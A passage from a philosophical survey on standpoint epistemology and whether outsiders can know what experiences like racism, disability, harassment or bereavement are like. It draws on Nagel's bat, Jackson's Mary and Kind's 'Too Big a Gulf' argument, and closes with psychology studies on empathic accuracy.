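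Dror accepts the weak version and, with one exception, rejects the strong one. *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* (Walter and Mossner, 2026) describes the thought experiment Dror uses, about a white activist called Jane. She knows every fact about the oppression of Black Americans that a person can learn without being Black, including the history and the statistics, but she does not know how it feels. Dror grants that this is an important gap, but denies that it leaves Jane with a worse understanding of how racism operates, because most claims about racism concern how people treat each other. For example, whether banks refuse more loans to Black applicants than to white applicants with the same income does not depend on anyone's feelings. Dror even suggests that historians and social scientists who can study such things systematically are best placed to understand them.

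The exception covers claims whose truth depends partly on how someone feels. For example, if a joke at an office party makes the only Black employee feel excluded, she is the first to know. Dror says that once she tells her colleagues, her feelings become evidence available to all of them.

The example of Jane is useful for separating feelings from other facts, but no real person is like her. Someone had to collect the facts in her books, and researchers may never have thought to ask about some things that Black people notice every day. Dror's argument shows that outsiders could in principle understand racism as well as its targets do, even if most never do.

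The exception may also be larger than it looks. Vanello (2025), in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, compares a survivor of the Holocaust with a historian of it. The historian can explain how widespread antisemitism helped make it possible, but could not simply replace the survivor as a witness. A survivor can say what it means to go on living as someone to whom this was done. Vanello argues that inflicting this pain was part of what made the Holocaust evil, so the survivor understands something about the wrong itself and not only about her own mind. He does not conclude that survivors are better placed overall. Survivors' books and interviews have taught other people a good deal, so at least part of what survivors understand can be passed on.

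Toole uses a comparison with epistemic peers to reach a conclusion close to Dror's. Living with a disadvantage can put someone in a better position than a peer to answer questions about it. Toole says that a disadvantaged position is necessary for this advantage, but neither necessary nor sufficient for a standpoint. She thinks Crasnow confused the advantage with a standpoint when discussing Collins's "outsider within". Only a Black woman can have that experience, but it does not follow that nobody else can reach the understanding that Black women have built on it.

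This is a sensible correction, but by Toole's own definition, having more evidence can be enough for an advantage, so a disadvantaged position is not always necessary. A researcher who has followed fifty wheelchair users around a city for a year may have more evidence about its pavements than any one of them. Toole's conclusion is more defensible. She says that disadvantage may be necessary for *some* advantages, and that outsiders can gather evidence of oppression from testimony and observation.

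Toole had earlier seemed less open to the idea that outsiders can learn what a group's members know. Tilton discusses a case from one of Toole's previous papers, in which two women watch a news report about a police officer accused of raping Black women. Moira, who is Black, comes away knowing that he is guilty, and June, who is white, does not. Toole wrote that Moira's race allowed her to know. In Walter and Mossner's account of the case, Moira knows that Black women might not go to the police for fear that nobody would believe them, which would help explain a long silence before the accusations. June's race explains why she didn't know about this fear, but she could quickly learn about it from a Black friend or the news.

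### Divided groups and mistaken members

Pohlhaus argued for admitting men by drawing on the old objection that women's lives differ too much for them to share a standpoint. A rich white woman and a poor Black woman live very differently, yet feminists think that either can theorize about the oppression of women in general. She asked why, if the differences among women do not prevent this, the differences between women and men should prevent men from doing the same.

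The argument is a little hasty, because two women may differ in most respects and both be afraid to walk home at night, and this shared fear might help them understand each other. But anyone who wants to show that no man can have this understanding has to name an experience that all women share, that all men lack, and that teaches something nobody could learn by hearing about it. It is much easier to show that many women have experiences that few men have, but this supports only the weak version of the inversion thesis.

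Members of a group can also be wrong about their own situation, as Marxists recognized when they wrote about "false consciousness". Engelstad (2025), in *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression*, cites an estimate by the psychologist John Jost that 40 or 50 per cent of people in disadvantaged groups, sometimes more, have an unconscious bias against their own group. Many also believe that the existing order is fair. Engelstad suggests that some people are too tired to question it and that others find the belief comforting. Susan Brison, who has written about surviving a sexual assault, says it can hurt less for a woman to believe she did something blameworthy than that a man could attack her anywhere, at any time, because she is a woman.

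Jost's percentages are weaker evidence against standpoint theory than they appear. A fat man might unconsciously prefer thin people and still know how doctors and airlines treat him. Disadvantaged people's beliefs that excuse the existing order are stronger evidence against the theory, because that order is what they are supposed to understand better than others do.

Standpoint theorists can answer with the achievement thesis. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, stresses that someone with a standpoint does not simply accept what disadvantaged people believe but interprets it, allowing for how ideology has distorted it. Engelstad adds that the advantage is reliable only when members of a group work together, because an exhausted person who would accept the official story when alone may question it with others. These are good answers, but they also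 weaken the case for excluding outsiders. If experience alone leaves many people mistaken, and they correct their mistakes by comparing and criticizing their beliefs, outsiders can learn from the same process, though they will still depend on members of the group to supply the experiences.

### Evidence that anyone can check

Cassandra Pinnick and Susan Hekman have raised a different objection to standpoint theory. As Toole explains it, philosophers commonly expect evidence to be open to everyone. It is then hard to see how something can count as evidence if disadvantaged people have privileged access to it, or what their privilege is if everyone has access.

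Toole argues that nothing prevents privileged people from reaching a standpoint and using the evidence it reveals. People may also not have found out everything they could. Anyone in Joan's building could have kept a diary of the lift's breakdowns, but only Joan did, because only she needed the lift every day. She has an advantage over the landlord until she shows him the diary, which then becomes public evidence.

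Joan's skill at judging doors is less like a diary, because she may not be able to explain how she does it. Other people do not have to take the skill on trust, even if she cannot teach it. They can ask her about twenty doors and count how often she is right.

### Whether feelings reveal facts

Walter and Mossner think that Dror, Tilton and Toole all give feelings too small a role. They start from what the philosopher Alison Jaggar calls "outlaw emotions", which conflict with what a person thinks she ought to feel. A woman who receives a sexist compliment may believe she should feel flattered but notice that she feels uneasy. Her unease gives her a reason to ask what is wrong with the compliment. So far, her advantage could be the weak kind, since someone else might reach the same answer more slowly. But Walter and Mossner also argue that some knowledge of oppression includes feeling, and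 that people who have never been targets of oppression can therefore never fully acquire it.

The philosopher Peter Goldie gives the example of a man standing by a frozen lake who knows from the temperature and the thickness of the ice that it is dangerous. Then he slips, hears the ice crack and is afraid. According to Goldie, he now thinks of the danger he already knew about in a completely new way.

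The writer Julia Serano describes a similar change. Before her gender transition, she knew that women face discrimination, but she assumed that men who harassed women were just expressing sexual interest in a rude, adolescent way. She fully understood what it was like only when men began to treat her as a woman and she heard the rage in their voices.

Walter and Mossner admit that a new way of thinking about a danger is not necessarily better, but they use sexual harassment to show that it can be. The same remark or touch may be harassment or flirtation depending on how the recipient experiences it. European Union law reflects this in its test of whether the conduct was intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive. A description of outward behaviour therefore cannot pick out every case of harassment and nothing else.

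In one thought experiment, a man who has never experienced harassment tries to learn about it from what women tell him. He makes a mental list of examples, including groping, catcalling and standing too close. Then he sees a colleague look at a woman's chest for a moment too long, and has to decide whether to add that. Next he hears a man tell a woman that she has a nice smile and should use it more often. The following day, at a team lunch, a senior woman puts her hand on a junior colleague's arm and says that with lips like hers she could get away with anything, and nobody reacts. However long his list becomes, he will meet cases that are not on it. According to this argument, a woman who has lived with harassment recognizes the pattern as a whole, much as people recognize a face without measuring its parts.

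This is a strong argument against learning from checklists, but people rarely learn that way. Walter and Mossner themselves compare harassment with apologies, which can take many forms and which people can fake by using the right words. Most people learn to recognize a real apology from many examples and a few corrections, without being able to state a rule. A man might learn to recognize harassment the same way, though more slowly and with more mistakes. The team lunch is also a doubtful example, because many women would be unsure about it too. Walter and Mossner agree that members of a group can disagree and make mistakes, and they have not shown that there are cases no outsider could ever learn to recognize. Without such cases, members and outsiders differ only in how often they are right, which Dror can accept.

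They might reply that the man lacks the feelings that connect the examples. But he may have felt something similar, perhaps under a boss who enjoyed humiliating him. The philosopher Martina Fürst has proposed that people can use related experiences in this way, so that a Black man could draw on how white people stare at him to imagine how men stare at women. Walter and Mossner answer that race and gender are not separable parts of experience, so a Black man cannot fully understand what his wife experiences by adding sexism to the racism he already knows. But if they are right, a white woman cannot fully understand the harassment of a Black woman either, and the group that shares the knowledge gets smaller each time class, age or disability is added.

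Walter and Mossner also point out how much Jane relies on what Black people tell her. If mathematicians stopped talking to her, she could work out more mathematics by herself, and if nobody would tell her about the ice, she could step onto it. If Black people stopped talking to her, however, she could not find out the rest by becoming Black. This is true, but it shows only that she has to learn from others. Historians of ancient Rome depend heavily on what Romans wrote down, and nobody concludes that they cannot learn about Rome. At one point Walter and Mossner say that privileged people could never produce these insights by themselves, which is much easier to believe than that they could never learn them.

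Larson argues the opposite, that allies (privileged people who act to improve a group's position) can gain knowledge from its members identical in content to what the members know at first hand. Allies do this by talking with members and listening to them until the two sides have worked out an account together. Walter and Mossner would deny that the content can be identical, since Joan's version includes a feeling that Tom's does not.

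The disagreement matters only if it affects what Tom can do. Suppose Joan explains to Tom that their manager is talking down to her by praising her for "coping so well". If Tom can then recognize the next such remark as reliably as she can, whatever he still lacks makes little difference to his understanding of how people treat her. If he still misses remarks that she and other disabled people notice, however much they teach him, Walter and Mossner have found an important limit. Unlike a thought experiment, a real experiment could help settle this.

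Michael Hannon objects that the strong version is obviously false if it means that outsiders can learn none of what members know, and trivial if it means that they cannot learn all of it, because nobody completely understands anyone else. Walter and Mossner reply that outsiders lack more than the feel of another person's life, because what they lack keeps them from recognizing oppression when they see it. This reply depends on their argument about harassment.

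### Ignorance as an excuse

Tilton also has a political objection to the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. People do not usually blame someone for not knowing what they could not have known. If privileged people cannot understand oppression, they have an excuse for saying and doing nothing about it, and may even win credit for being enlightened by admitting their limits. Mills, by contrast, described white people as actively maintaining their ignorance of racism because it benefits them, and added that some overcome it. The thesis would also leave research on combined forms of oppression to the people who suffer them. Few of these people become academics, and those who do gain a social status that, according to the thesis, would limit what they can understand.

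Walter and Mossner rightly respond that a claim can have bad consequences and still be true, although Tilton also uses Lerner as separate evidence that the thesis is false. They also think the thesis excuses less than Tilton fears. Even if a man can never understand sexism completely, he can understand a great deal of it, and women can blame him for not trying. Dror, on the other side, concedes that catching up may take so much time and work that a privileged person has a reasonable excuse for knowing less. Both sides therefore have to ask how much effort it is fair to expect.

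Some people who say they cannot know may mean that they should not speak. Tilton suspects that many of them have moral worries, for instance about building a career on the study of injustices that keep other people out of universities. She thinks these worries deserve a proper discussion, and that pleading ignorance cuts it short. Tom may have a good reason to let Joan answer the committee's question. But she has told him about the lift several times, so he cannot say he had no way of knowing.

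## Whether you can know what an experience is like without having it

Lidal Dror thinks outsiders can learn almost everything about how racism works, but he makes an exception for how it feels. Many philosophers believe more generally that nobody can know how an experience feels without having had it. Their best-known examples are the sonar of bats and a scientist who has never seen red. These cases are very different from that of two colleagues, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and it is not obvious that the same conclusion applies.

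### What Nagel said about bats and people

In *What is it like to be a bat?*, a paper on how the mind is related to the brain, Nagel (1974) proposed that a creature has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature. He chose bats because few people doubt that they, as mammals, have experiences, but they perceive the world very differently from humans. Most bats use echolocation, judging the distance, size and motion of objects from the echoes of their rapid, high-pitched shrieks.

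A man trying to imagine being a bat might picture himself with webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel pointed out that this could tell him only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. People imagine new experiences by adding to, subtracting from or altering those they have had, and Nagel thought nothing in human experience was close enough to echolocation to start from. He did think people could form a rough idea of a bat's life, since bats presumably feel some versions of pain, fear and hunger. McGinn, in *On Not Knowing What It's Like*, likewise claims to know a little about the bat's experiences that resemble his own, but nothing about its experience of echolocation.

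Nagel thought that the same problem arises between some people. He said that he had no access to the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth, and that such a person presumably had no access to his. Shutting one's eyes and blocking one's ears does not seem to help, because a person used to light and sound notices their absence. Still, someone who can see and hear and someone deaf and blind from birth may both know what it is like to be tired, or to wait for a visitor who is late.

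But Nagel thought it "often possible" to take up a point of view other than one's own. On his account, a point of view belongs to a type of creature or person, not to a single individual. He expected people to succeed less often the more they differ from whoever they are trying to understand. Kind reports that even after she explains why Nagel needed an animal as strange as a bat, her students tend to conclude from his argument that nobody can know what it is like to be anyone else. That conclusion does not follow, and his argument counts against Tom only if Tom differs from Joan roughly as a man differs from a bat.

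### Mary, Vegemite and children

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a room where she sees only black and white. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, held that Mary gains abilities rather than learning a fact, because she can now remember, imagine and recognize the experience of seeing red. Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, defended Jackson against this reply. The dispute matters a great deal for whether the world is wholly physical, but it matters less to Tom, because both sides agree that Mary's books did not give her what she got from seeing red.

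On Lewis's account, knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities, which someone could in principle acquire without having the experience. Lewis accepted this, but he was thinking of magic or future neuroscience, which might put a person's brain into the right state. He thought that in ordinary life, anyone who had never smelled a skunk did not know what it was like. Lewis never tasted Vegemite, and most philosophers would say that he knew nothing about what it is like to taste it. Lee, who thinks such knowledge can be approximate, argues that Lewis knew something about it.

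Abilities also differ among people who have had the same experience. Cath describes someone who has looked around a room many times but has a severely impaired ability to form mental images. Someone who has only seen a photograph of the room, but visualizes very well, may be better at imagining what it is like to look around it. If Lewis was right that knowing what an experience is like consists of having certain abilities, people who have had an experience do not necessarily know what it is like better than everyone who has not.

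L. A. Paul applied the lesson of Mary to major decisions in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person cannot know what it is like before having it, and one of her main examples is having a first child. Couples often decide whether to have children by imagining parenthood and comparing it with staying childless. Paul argues that this is irrational, because they cannot judge even roughly how good parenthood would be for them. She also argues that a man who has always lived in a rich Western country cannot know what life is like for a poor Ethiopian woman, and that she cannot know what his life is like if she has never left her village.

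Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, objects that Paul's argument about children works only if "know" means the same thing throughout. A childless woman trivially lacks the knowledge that comes from having had a child. But she may have looked after her younger brothers and talked for years with friends who are parents, which would give her partial knowledge. Paul would have to show that this is too little for even a rough judgement.

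Partial knowledge of an experience is sometimes enough to make a good decision about it, depending on what is missing. A woman who was miserable whenever she had to look after a baby has learned something relevant to deciding whether to have a child. But she has not felt love for a child of her own, and if that love would outweigh the misery, what she knows could lead her to the wrong choice.

### The argument that the gulf is too wide

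Neither Nagel nor Jackson was arguing about race, disability or bereavement. Kind tries to construct the argument that would extend their pessimism to such cases, to see whether it works. She calls this six-step argument the "Too Big a Gulf" argument.

1. A person cannot directly have the experiences that belong to someone else's life.
2. So if she is to find out what that life is like, she has to imagine it.
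3. To imagine it, she has to rework material from her own past experience.
4. If the other life is vastly different from hers, her past experience does not give her enough material.
5. So she cannot imagine it.
6. So she cannot find out what it is like.

Kind takes "vastly different" to include at least differences of race, gender, ethnicity, class and disability, as well as the difference between people who have and have not been through something like war, sexual assault or the death of a child.

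The first step is true, but it is as true of close friends as of strangers. Atiq and Duncan, in *I Feel Your Pain*, explain why by distinguishing four more or less literal meanings of "I feel your pain." Two people might feel one and the same pain, or have part of a single pain in common. Or they might have separate pains that feel exactly alike or only partly alike.

Many philosophers think two people could never share a single pain, because a pain's identity depends partly on who has it. The most plausible exception is twins joined at the head who share some brain tissue, but philosophers disagree about them. Two separate pains could, in principle, feel exactly alike. Atiq and Duncan imagine God making a perfect copy of the actor Elijah Wood, with all his memories and an identical body, and see no reason why the two could not have exactly matching experiences. Ordinary people's experiences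 cannot match exactly, because their memories, beliefs and bodies differ and affect how a pain or a fear feels.

People often have pains that are partly alike. Two friends who get sunburned at the beach both feel burning. Some likeness is necessary for one person to feel another's pain, since a man with a cramp in his calf does not feel the pain of a friend with a broken heart. But Atiq and Duncan doubt that there is a simple rule for how much likeness is enough. Tom's frustration at the foot of a staircase was partly like Joan's at the broken lift, but Atiq and Duncan's account gives no way to decide whether it was similar enough for him to say that he felt what she feels.

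Tom's claim may also weaken with time. Atiq and Duncan argue that people lose some detailed knowledge of an experience very soon after it ends, which is why tasting an unusual fruit again after years can feel like being reminded of something. Tom will still remember that the stairs were exhausting after he has forgotten much of what the exhaustion was like.

Thomas Raleigh has argued that if two people cannot have the same pain, it makes no sense to compare how their pains feel, since each exists only from one person's viewpoint. Atiq and Duncan reply that every photograph of a toy fire engine is taken from some angle, yet people can still compare two of them. The analogy shows that things tied to a viewpoint can resemble each other. But nobody can lay Tom's frustration and Joan's side by side like photographs, so the two have to rely on what they tell each other and how they behave.

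### Building from other experiences

If people can share at most partly similar experiences, the argument depends on its fourth step, the claim that past experience gives people too little material when lives differ greatly. Kind uses "imaginative scaffolding" to mean building from experiences a person has had towards one she has not.

Tom could try this by remembering when he stood at the foot of the station stairs, unable to go up. He would then imagine the scene without the pain in his ankle or the appointment to hand back his crutches, and with twenty years of practice and an employer who might quietly doubt that he can travel. The result will be wrong in places, perhaps because he forgets to leave out his feeling that he has lost something, but Joan can tell him so.

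Some experiences may be impossible to imagine by combining parts of experiences one has already had. Cath reports a suggestion by Kind and the philosopher Preston Werner that very simple sensory experiences might have no parts. If seeing red has no parts, it can't share one with anything Mary has seen, so she can't use her past experiences to imagine it. Kind is not sure that any experience is that simple. But the suggestion would explain why Mary's case is so convincing and why it is a poor guide to other cases. Living with a disability, going to war and moving to a new country all have many parts, and most adults have experienced some of those parts in other situations.

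The main reason to think scaffolding will also fail between people comes from Catriona Mackenzie and Jackie Leach Scully, who point out that people imagine with their own bodies and histories. They consider someone with typical hands who tries to imagine having ectrodactyly, a genetic condition in which fingers or toes are missing. If she taped some of her fingers together for a day, she would learn how it feels to lose the use of fingers she relies on, whereas a person born with the condition has lost nothing and learned to hold a pencil with the hand she has. The man with webbed arms in Nagel's example makes the same mistake.

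The objection is serious, and it applies both to Tom's crutches and to technology sold as a way to experience other people's lives. In 2017 some chief executives at an Australian charity event put on virtual reality headsets that simulated being homeless. Unlike homeless people, they knew that they were in a simulation, that it would soon end and that they could take the headset off. The philosopher Erick Ramirez, drawing on Nagel, concludes that virtual reality can show users only what it would be like for the users themselves to have such experiences. He adds that race, gender, class and nationality affect how each user experiences the same scene.

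Cath accepts most of this but not the conclusion that the executives could learn nothing about how homelessness feels. A simulated experience can differ from the real one and still share something with it, such as being cold on a pavement while people walk past. The embodiment objection doesn't rule out understanding either. Kind notes that Mackenzie and Scully themselves describe imagining ectrodactyly as likely to be extremely difficult, not impossible. Their point about the body also applies less to some of the differences that Kind includes. A bereaved father and the friend trying to understand him, for example, may have similar bodies.

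Kind uses this difference between very hard and impossible as one of three replies to the argument. Anyone who defends the argument's conclusion has to show that people cannot understand vastly different lives even in principle, not just that they usually fail or are far too confident. She thinks many writers who seem to make the stronger claim are really making the weaker one.

Her second reply draws on literature. Many people read partly to find out what other lives are like. Barack Obama said that reading fiction had helped him, as president, to imagine what was going on in people's lives. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, newspapers recommended novels and memoirs by Black writers to white readers, partly for this purpose. The philosopher Susan Brison says that Patricia Williams's autobiographical essays give readers imaginative access to what it is like to be a victim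 of racial discrimination. Kind argues that if a book can do that, the fourth step is false.

This reply is weaker than the one about difficulty because it relies on readers' own impressions. A reader who has misunderstood a memoir may feel just as enlightened as one who has understood it. Elaine Scarry, who generally doubts that people can imagine one another, makes exceptions for *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, a white American woman's novel about slavery, and *A Passage to India*, an Englishman's novel about India under British rule. If the books give access to the lives of enslaved people and colonized Indians, two outsiders succeeded in imagining those lives. But Scarry's examples could equally suggest that readers who are outsiders themselves are easy to satisfy.

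Kind's remaining reply is that understanding comes in degrees and so need not be complete. Cath thinks she gains nothing by switching from "know" to "understand", because it sounds just as odd to say that Mary *understands* what it is like to see red before she has seen it. He adds that many kinds of knowledge come in degrees too. A person can know in part why the Roman Empire fell, and a man who moved to Australia as an adult may know what it is like to live there less well than a woman who has been there all her life. Whether the term is "knowledge" or "understanding", Tom does not need a complete grasp of Joan's life to have some grasp of it.

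### What other people can tell you

The second step of the "Too Big a Gulf" argument is also weak, because it overlooks the possibility of asking someone who has had the experience. Karl Marlantes, who fought in Vietnam, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people thinking of enlisting and for politicians who might send them to fight. The Indigenous Australian journalist Stan Grant responded to the racist abuse of the footballer Adam Goodes by offering to tell readers "what it is like for us". If only people who have had an experience can know what it is like, neither writer could give his readers the knowledge he offered.

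Cath compares knowing what something is like to knowing when a play starts. Both involve knowing the answer to a question, and people can usually pass on answers by stating them. But Marlantes cannot give his readers the experience of combat. To resolve this puzzle, Cath divides knowledge of how an experience feels into three grades.

Cath calls the highest grade gold. A veteran has gold knowledge because her idea of how war feels comes from paying attention to her own experience of war. The lowest grade, bronze, is the knowledge of someone who has only read about war. She can know many truths about how it feels without connecting them to any feeling of her own. Cath's example of silver, the middle grade, is an ambulance officer who has never been to war but has spent years among people who were badly injured, in shock and sometimes violent. When she reads Marlantes or talks to veterans,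 she learns which of her memories resemble theirs, and she can think that war must feel partly like *this*.

So testimony can provide bronze knowledge directly, and it helps people gain silver knowledge by telling them which of their own experiences to build from. Knowledge within each grade also comes in degrees. Someone who has read only about soldiers' guilt and shame knows less about how war feels than someone who has also read about their comradeship and their elation in combat.

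Cath thinks this explains why people so firmly deny that outsiders can know. When someone says without qualification that a person knows what it is like to go to war, listeners take it to mean that the person has been. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has interviewed hundreds of veterans but has never gone to war, so the statement sounds false of her. But someone who has read nothing about war can say that Sherman knows what it is like better than he does without misleading anyone.

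The name "bronze" overrates the lowest grade. Before she leaves her room, Mary could point at a scan of someone's brain and say truly that *that* is how it feels to see red, and by Cath's definition she would have bronze knowledge. Most people would say that she knew a fact about the experience but still had no idea what it is like. Silver is the more important part of his proposal, because the ambulance officer does have some grasp of the feeling. But silver covers a wide range, from memories that closely match the veterans' to memories that barely do, and she may not be able to tell where hers fall.

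### Echolocation, grief and racism

The pessimistic argument is strongest for echolocation, but Kind notes that some blind people have learned to echolocate, and that echolocation might not be so different from hearing. A blind woman who finds a doorway by its echo may have material for imagining a bat's experience that Nagel lacked. But she cannot find out whether her experience resembles a bat's, and nobody who imagines a bat's life can learn what they got wrong, because the bat cannot tell them. Tom's situation is very different, because Joan can easily correct him if he pictures her morning wrongly.

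A bereaved parent's grief is different, because its ordinary parts are familiar to people who have not lost a child. In the musical *Hamilton*, a song about Alexander and Eliza Hamilton after the death of their son describes their suffering as unimaginable. A man with no children whose sister has died knows what it is like to reach for the phone to call someone and then remember that they are dead. Another man, whose daughter is alive, once lost sight of her for ten minutes in a crowded shop. Both men have some material for imagining what the Hamiltons felt.

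Someone who knows the parts of an experience might still put them together wrongly. Cath considers the worry that experiences combine in unexpected ways, and answers that he knows well what it would be like to eat a kiwifruit while walking down Sydney Road, though he has only ever done these things separately. That example is convincing, but Cath also takes from Ole Koksvik the observation that an intense mood can make even a familiar walk a very different experience, and grief is probably more like such a mood. A father who laughs at a joke a month after the funeral may feel guilty, and someone who has imagined love and loss separately might not think of that, though he could learn it if the father told him. So the claim that such a person has too little material to start from seems false here, although without help he may leave out much of what matters most.

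The third case is the daily strain of racism that Claudia Rankine describes. She writes that no mode of empathy can "replicate" it, and she lists ordinary things that can get a Black person killed, including putting hands in pockets, playing music, driving and walking at night. If replicating the strain means feeling it as Black people do, Rankine is right, and neither Kind nor Cath has to disagree. A white woman cannot come to feel it that way by reading the list. Walking down the same street would not be enough either, because the police would see that she is white.

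She might still come to know something of what it is like. Suppose she once lived with a violent husband, and remembers listening for his key in the door and checking each remark before she made it. To get closer to what Rankine describes, she would have to imagine that the danger came from strangers, some of them police officers, that she could not escape it by moving out, and that she had to teach her children the same caution. Her picture would be incomplete, but unlike Mary, she would have some experience of the right kind.

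Someone who uses a simulation to learn what another person's experience is like may notice only what she would have felt herself. The philosopher Helen Ngo, whom Cath discusses, points out that a white person who takes part in a simulation of everyday racist slights may come away thinking that the slights are trivial or not racist. People of colour have met such slights before and know what they mean, and that knowledge affects how the next one feels. The simulation could therefore leave a white user more confident and less well informed than before. But part of what she lacks is knowledge of what the slights mean, which other people can explain to her.

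### Why understanding may be easier in one direction

The philosopher George Yancy has often written that white people fail to understand Black people's lives. An interviewer, Cliff Sosis, suggested that Yancy was underestimating people's ability to understand one another, and added that he himself was not a bat. Yancy replied that being white in America is enough to make someone fail.

Yancy bases this view on how people live. Like earlier writers on double consciousness, he says that Black people have to understand the white world as well as their own, while white people can mostly avoid the Black world. They don't have to read the few children's books about Black children or watch films in which Black actors play serious roles. Kind takes this as evidence that understanding across race is very hard, not that it is impossible. If white people fail to understand partly because they avoid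 Black people's lives, they might understand more if they stopped avoiding them. And if Black people do understand white people, then understanding across race is possible in at least one direction.

But Yancy seems to describe mostly an ability to work out what white people are thinking and what they will do, which is closer to empathic accuracy than to knowing what their experience is like. A Black man might predict exactly how a shop assistant will react to him and still find it hard to imagine walking into a shop without thinking about his race. He does have more to go on than a white person trying to imagine his life, because so many films and novels are about people who never have to think about their race. Still, it does not follow that he knows what those people's lives are like as well as he knows how they will behave.

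In a 2004 essay, Janine Jones gives another reason for the imbalance. She writes about "goodwill whites", who harm Black people without meaning to or realizing it. On her account, a person understands someone else by finding or constructing a matching experience of her own, then working out how the two correspond. Goodwill whites often have no matching experience. They also tend to misdescribe their own side of the comparison, because they see race as something other people have and themselves as simply normal.

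Suppose a white woman hears that a security guard followed her Black colleague around a shop. She remembers a shop assistant who was rude to her and says that some staff are like that with everyone. The similarity is real, since both women were annoyed and embarrassed. But nobody has ever suspected her of theft because of her race, and she overlooks this because she does not think of it as a fact about herself. Black Americans are less likely to make the same mistake, since other people keep reminding them of their race.

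People can learn to stop making this mistake. In a passage addressed to a Black child, Jones says that some white people can see into the child's heart because they live in the same society and share some experiences and stories with the child. Kind reasonably concludes that even Jones, who is far from optimistic, thinks this kind of understanding is possible.

### Differences within a group

Kind writes throughout about broad types of experience, such as being a bereaved parent or being Black in America, and she acknowledges that people who share a type of experience do not all feel the same. This variation is more of a problem for her opponents than for her, because it makes the boundary between insiders and outsiders less sharp.

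Cath imagines Marama, who has been caving, and Bill, who is claustrophobic. Marama knows what caving is like for her, and if she doesn't know about Bill's claustrophobia, she may assume that it is much the same for him. She would then be wrong about what he feels underground, even though she has been caving herself. Someone who has never entered a cave but once panicked in a stuck lift might guess better.

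Joan's friend Peter has used a wheelchair for as long as she has. But suppose he climbed mountains every weekend until an accident injured his spine, while Joan had been too ill since childhood to walk far and got about much more easily once she had a wheelchair. Peter knows far more than Tom about kerbs, heavy doors and strangers who talk over his head. But his wheelchair may still remind him of what he lost, and in that respect his experience is closer to Tom's six weeks on crutches than to Joan's twenty years in a wheelchair. If he tells Joan he knows how much she misses walking, he will make the same mistake Tom might make.

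Cath describes two friends, Peter and Joan, who belong to a student group for LGBTQIA+ people and differ in gender, sexual orientation, race and class. Both have come out to their families, and they may find support in what their experiences have in common while learning from each other how they differ. It would be silly to conclude that they have no experience in common, because if people had to match in every respect to share an experience, almost nobody would share one.

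Peter's history also differs from Joan's, so anyone who thinks Tom's different history prevents him from understanding her experience must explain why Peter's doesn't do the same. The natural answer is that Peter's life is like Joan's in more ways, or in ways that matter more. But likeness comes in degrees, so by the same reasoning Tom has at least a little of the understanding Peter has. And a colleague who has never used crutches or a wheelchair, but has heard Joan talk about her childhood, could know some things better than either of them, such as whether she misses walking.

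## Experiments on whether shared experience improves understanding

*Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020) reports that in all four of its studies, having had a similar bad experience was associated with judging another person's feelings less accurately. The three psychologists had expected the opposite, as did most participants in the two studies that asked about it (77 per cent in one and 81 per cent in the other). If the researchers measured the right thing, this is evidence against the idea that shared experience improves understanding.

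### How to score a guess about feelings

In William Ickes's method, coders compare written guesses with the speaker's own notes. Israelashvili and colleagues compare numerical ratings instead. Each woman in their videos describes something upsetting from her own life, then watches herself and rates how strongly she felt each of ten emotions, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Viewers rate her on the same scales. The researchers take the absolute difference between her rating and the viewer's for each emotion, add up the ten differences, and average the totals over all the videos. They then make the result negative so that a higher score means a better guess.

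Suppose Joan makes a video about the morning when the lift broke down, and Tom watches it.

| Emotion | Joan's rating | Tom's guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Rage | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disappointment | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Fear | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sadness | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Worry | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Confusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surprise | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Embarrassment | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Guilt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
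| **Total** | | | **10** |

Tom scores −10, which would be a good result. In Study 1, viewers were off by about 16 points on average, or roughly 1.5 points per emotion, with individual errors ranging from 8 to 31. Half of Tom's error comes from his ratings of sadness and embarrassment, feelings he may remember from his own weeks on crutches.

Under this scoring method, a viewer who rated every emotion 1 without watching the video would also be exactly 10 points off, because Joan felt most of the ten emotions faintly or not at all. A viewer who ranked her feelings in the right order but rated each one two points too high would be 20 points off.

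Other researchers ask viewers to move a slider while the video plays, then correlate its movements with those of the speaker's own slider. A viewer who is always two points too high can still get a perfect score, because her slider rises and falls with the speaker's.

### New mothers judging new mothers

Israelashvili and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment that directly tested whether similar experience helps people recognize emotions. In 2010, Hodges and four colleagues showed 60 women videos of 20 new mothers. Twenty of the viewers had never been mothers, 20 were pregnant with their first child, and 20 had just given birth to their first.

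Women whose experience was closer to that of the mother they watched on video expressed more empathic concern. The mothers in the videos, when they saw the viewers' responses, also felt better understood by those with closer experience. But closer experience did not make the viewers more accurate. Viewers who were new mothers tended to project their own experiences onto the women they watched. A viewer who had found the first weeks lonely, for instance, might hear loneliness in another woman's story about a quiet house.

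With only 20 women in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Israelashvili and colleagues add that Hodges's team had not set criteria for accuracy in advance. Still, the experiment has a strength that later ones lack, because whether a woman has given birth is a plain fact and does not depend on the viewers' own opinion of how similar their lives were.

*Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy* also supports the finding about concern. It describes a study in which people listened to a conversation between a rape victim and her therapist. Listeners who had experienced abusive behaviour themselves showed more empathy for her. If shared experience usually makes people kinder, that may explain why so many assume it also makes them more perceptive.

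### Similar experiences and worse guesses

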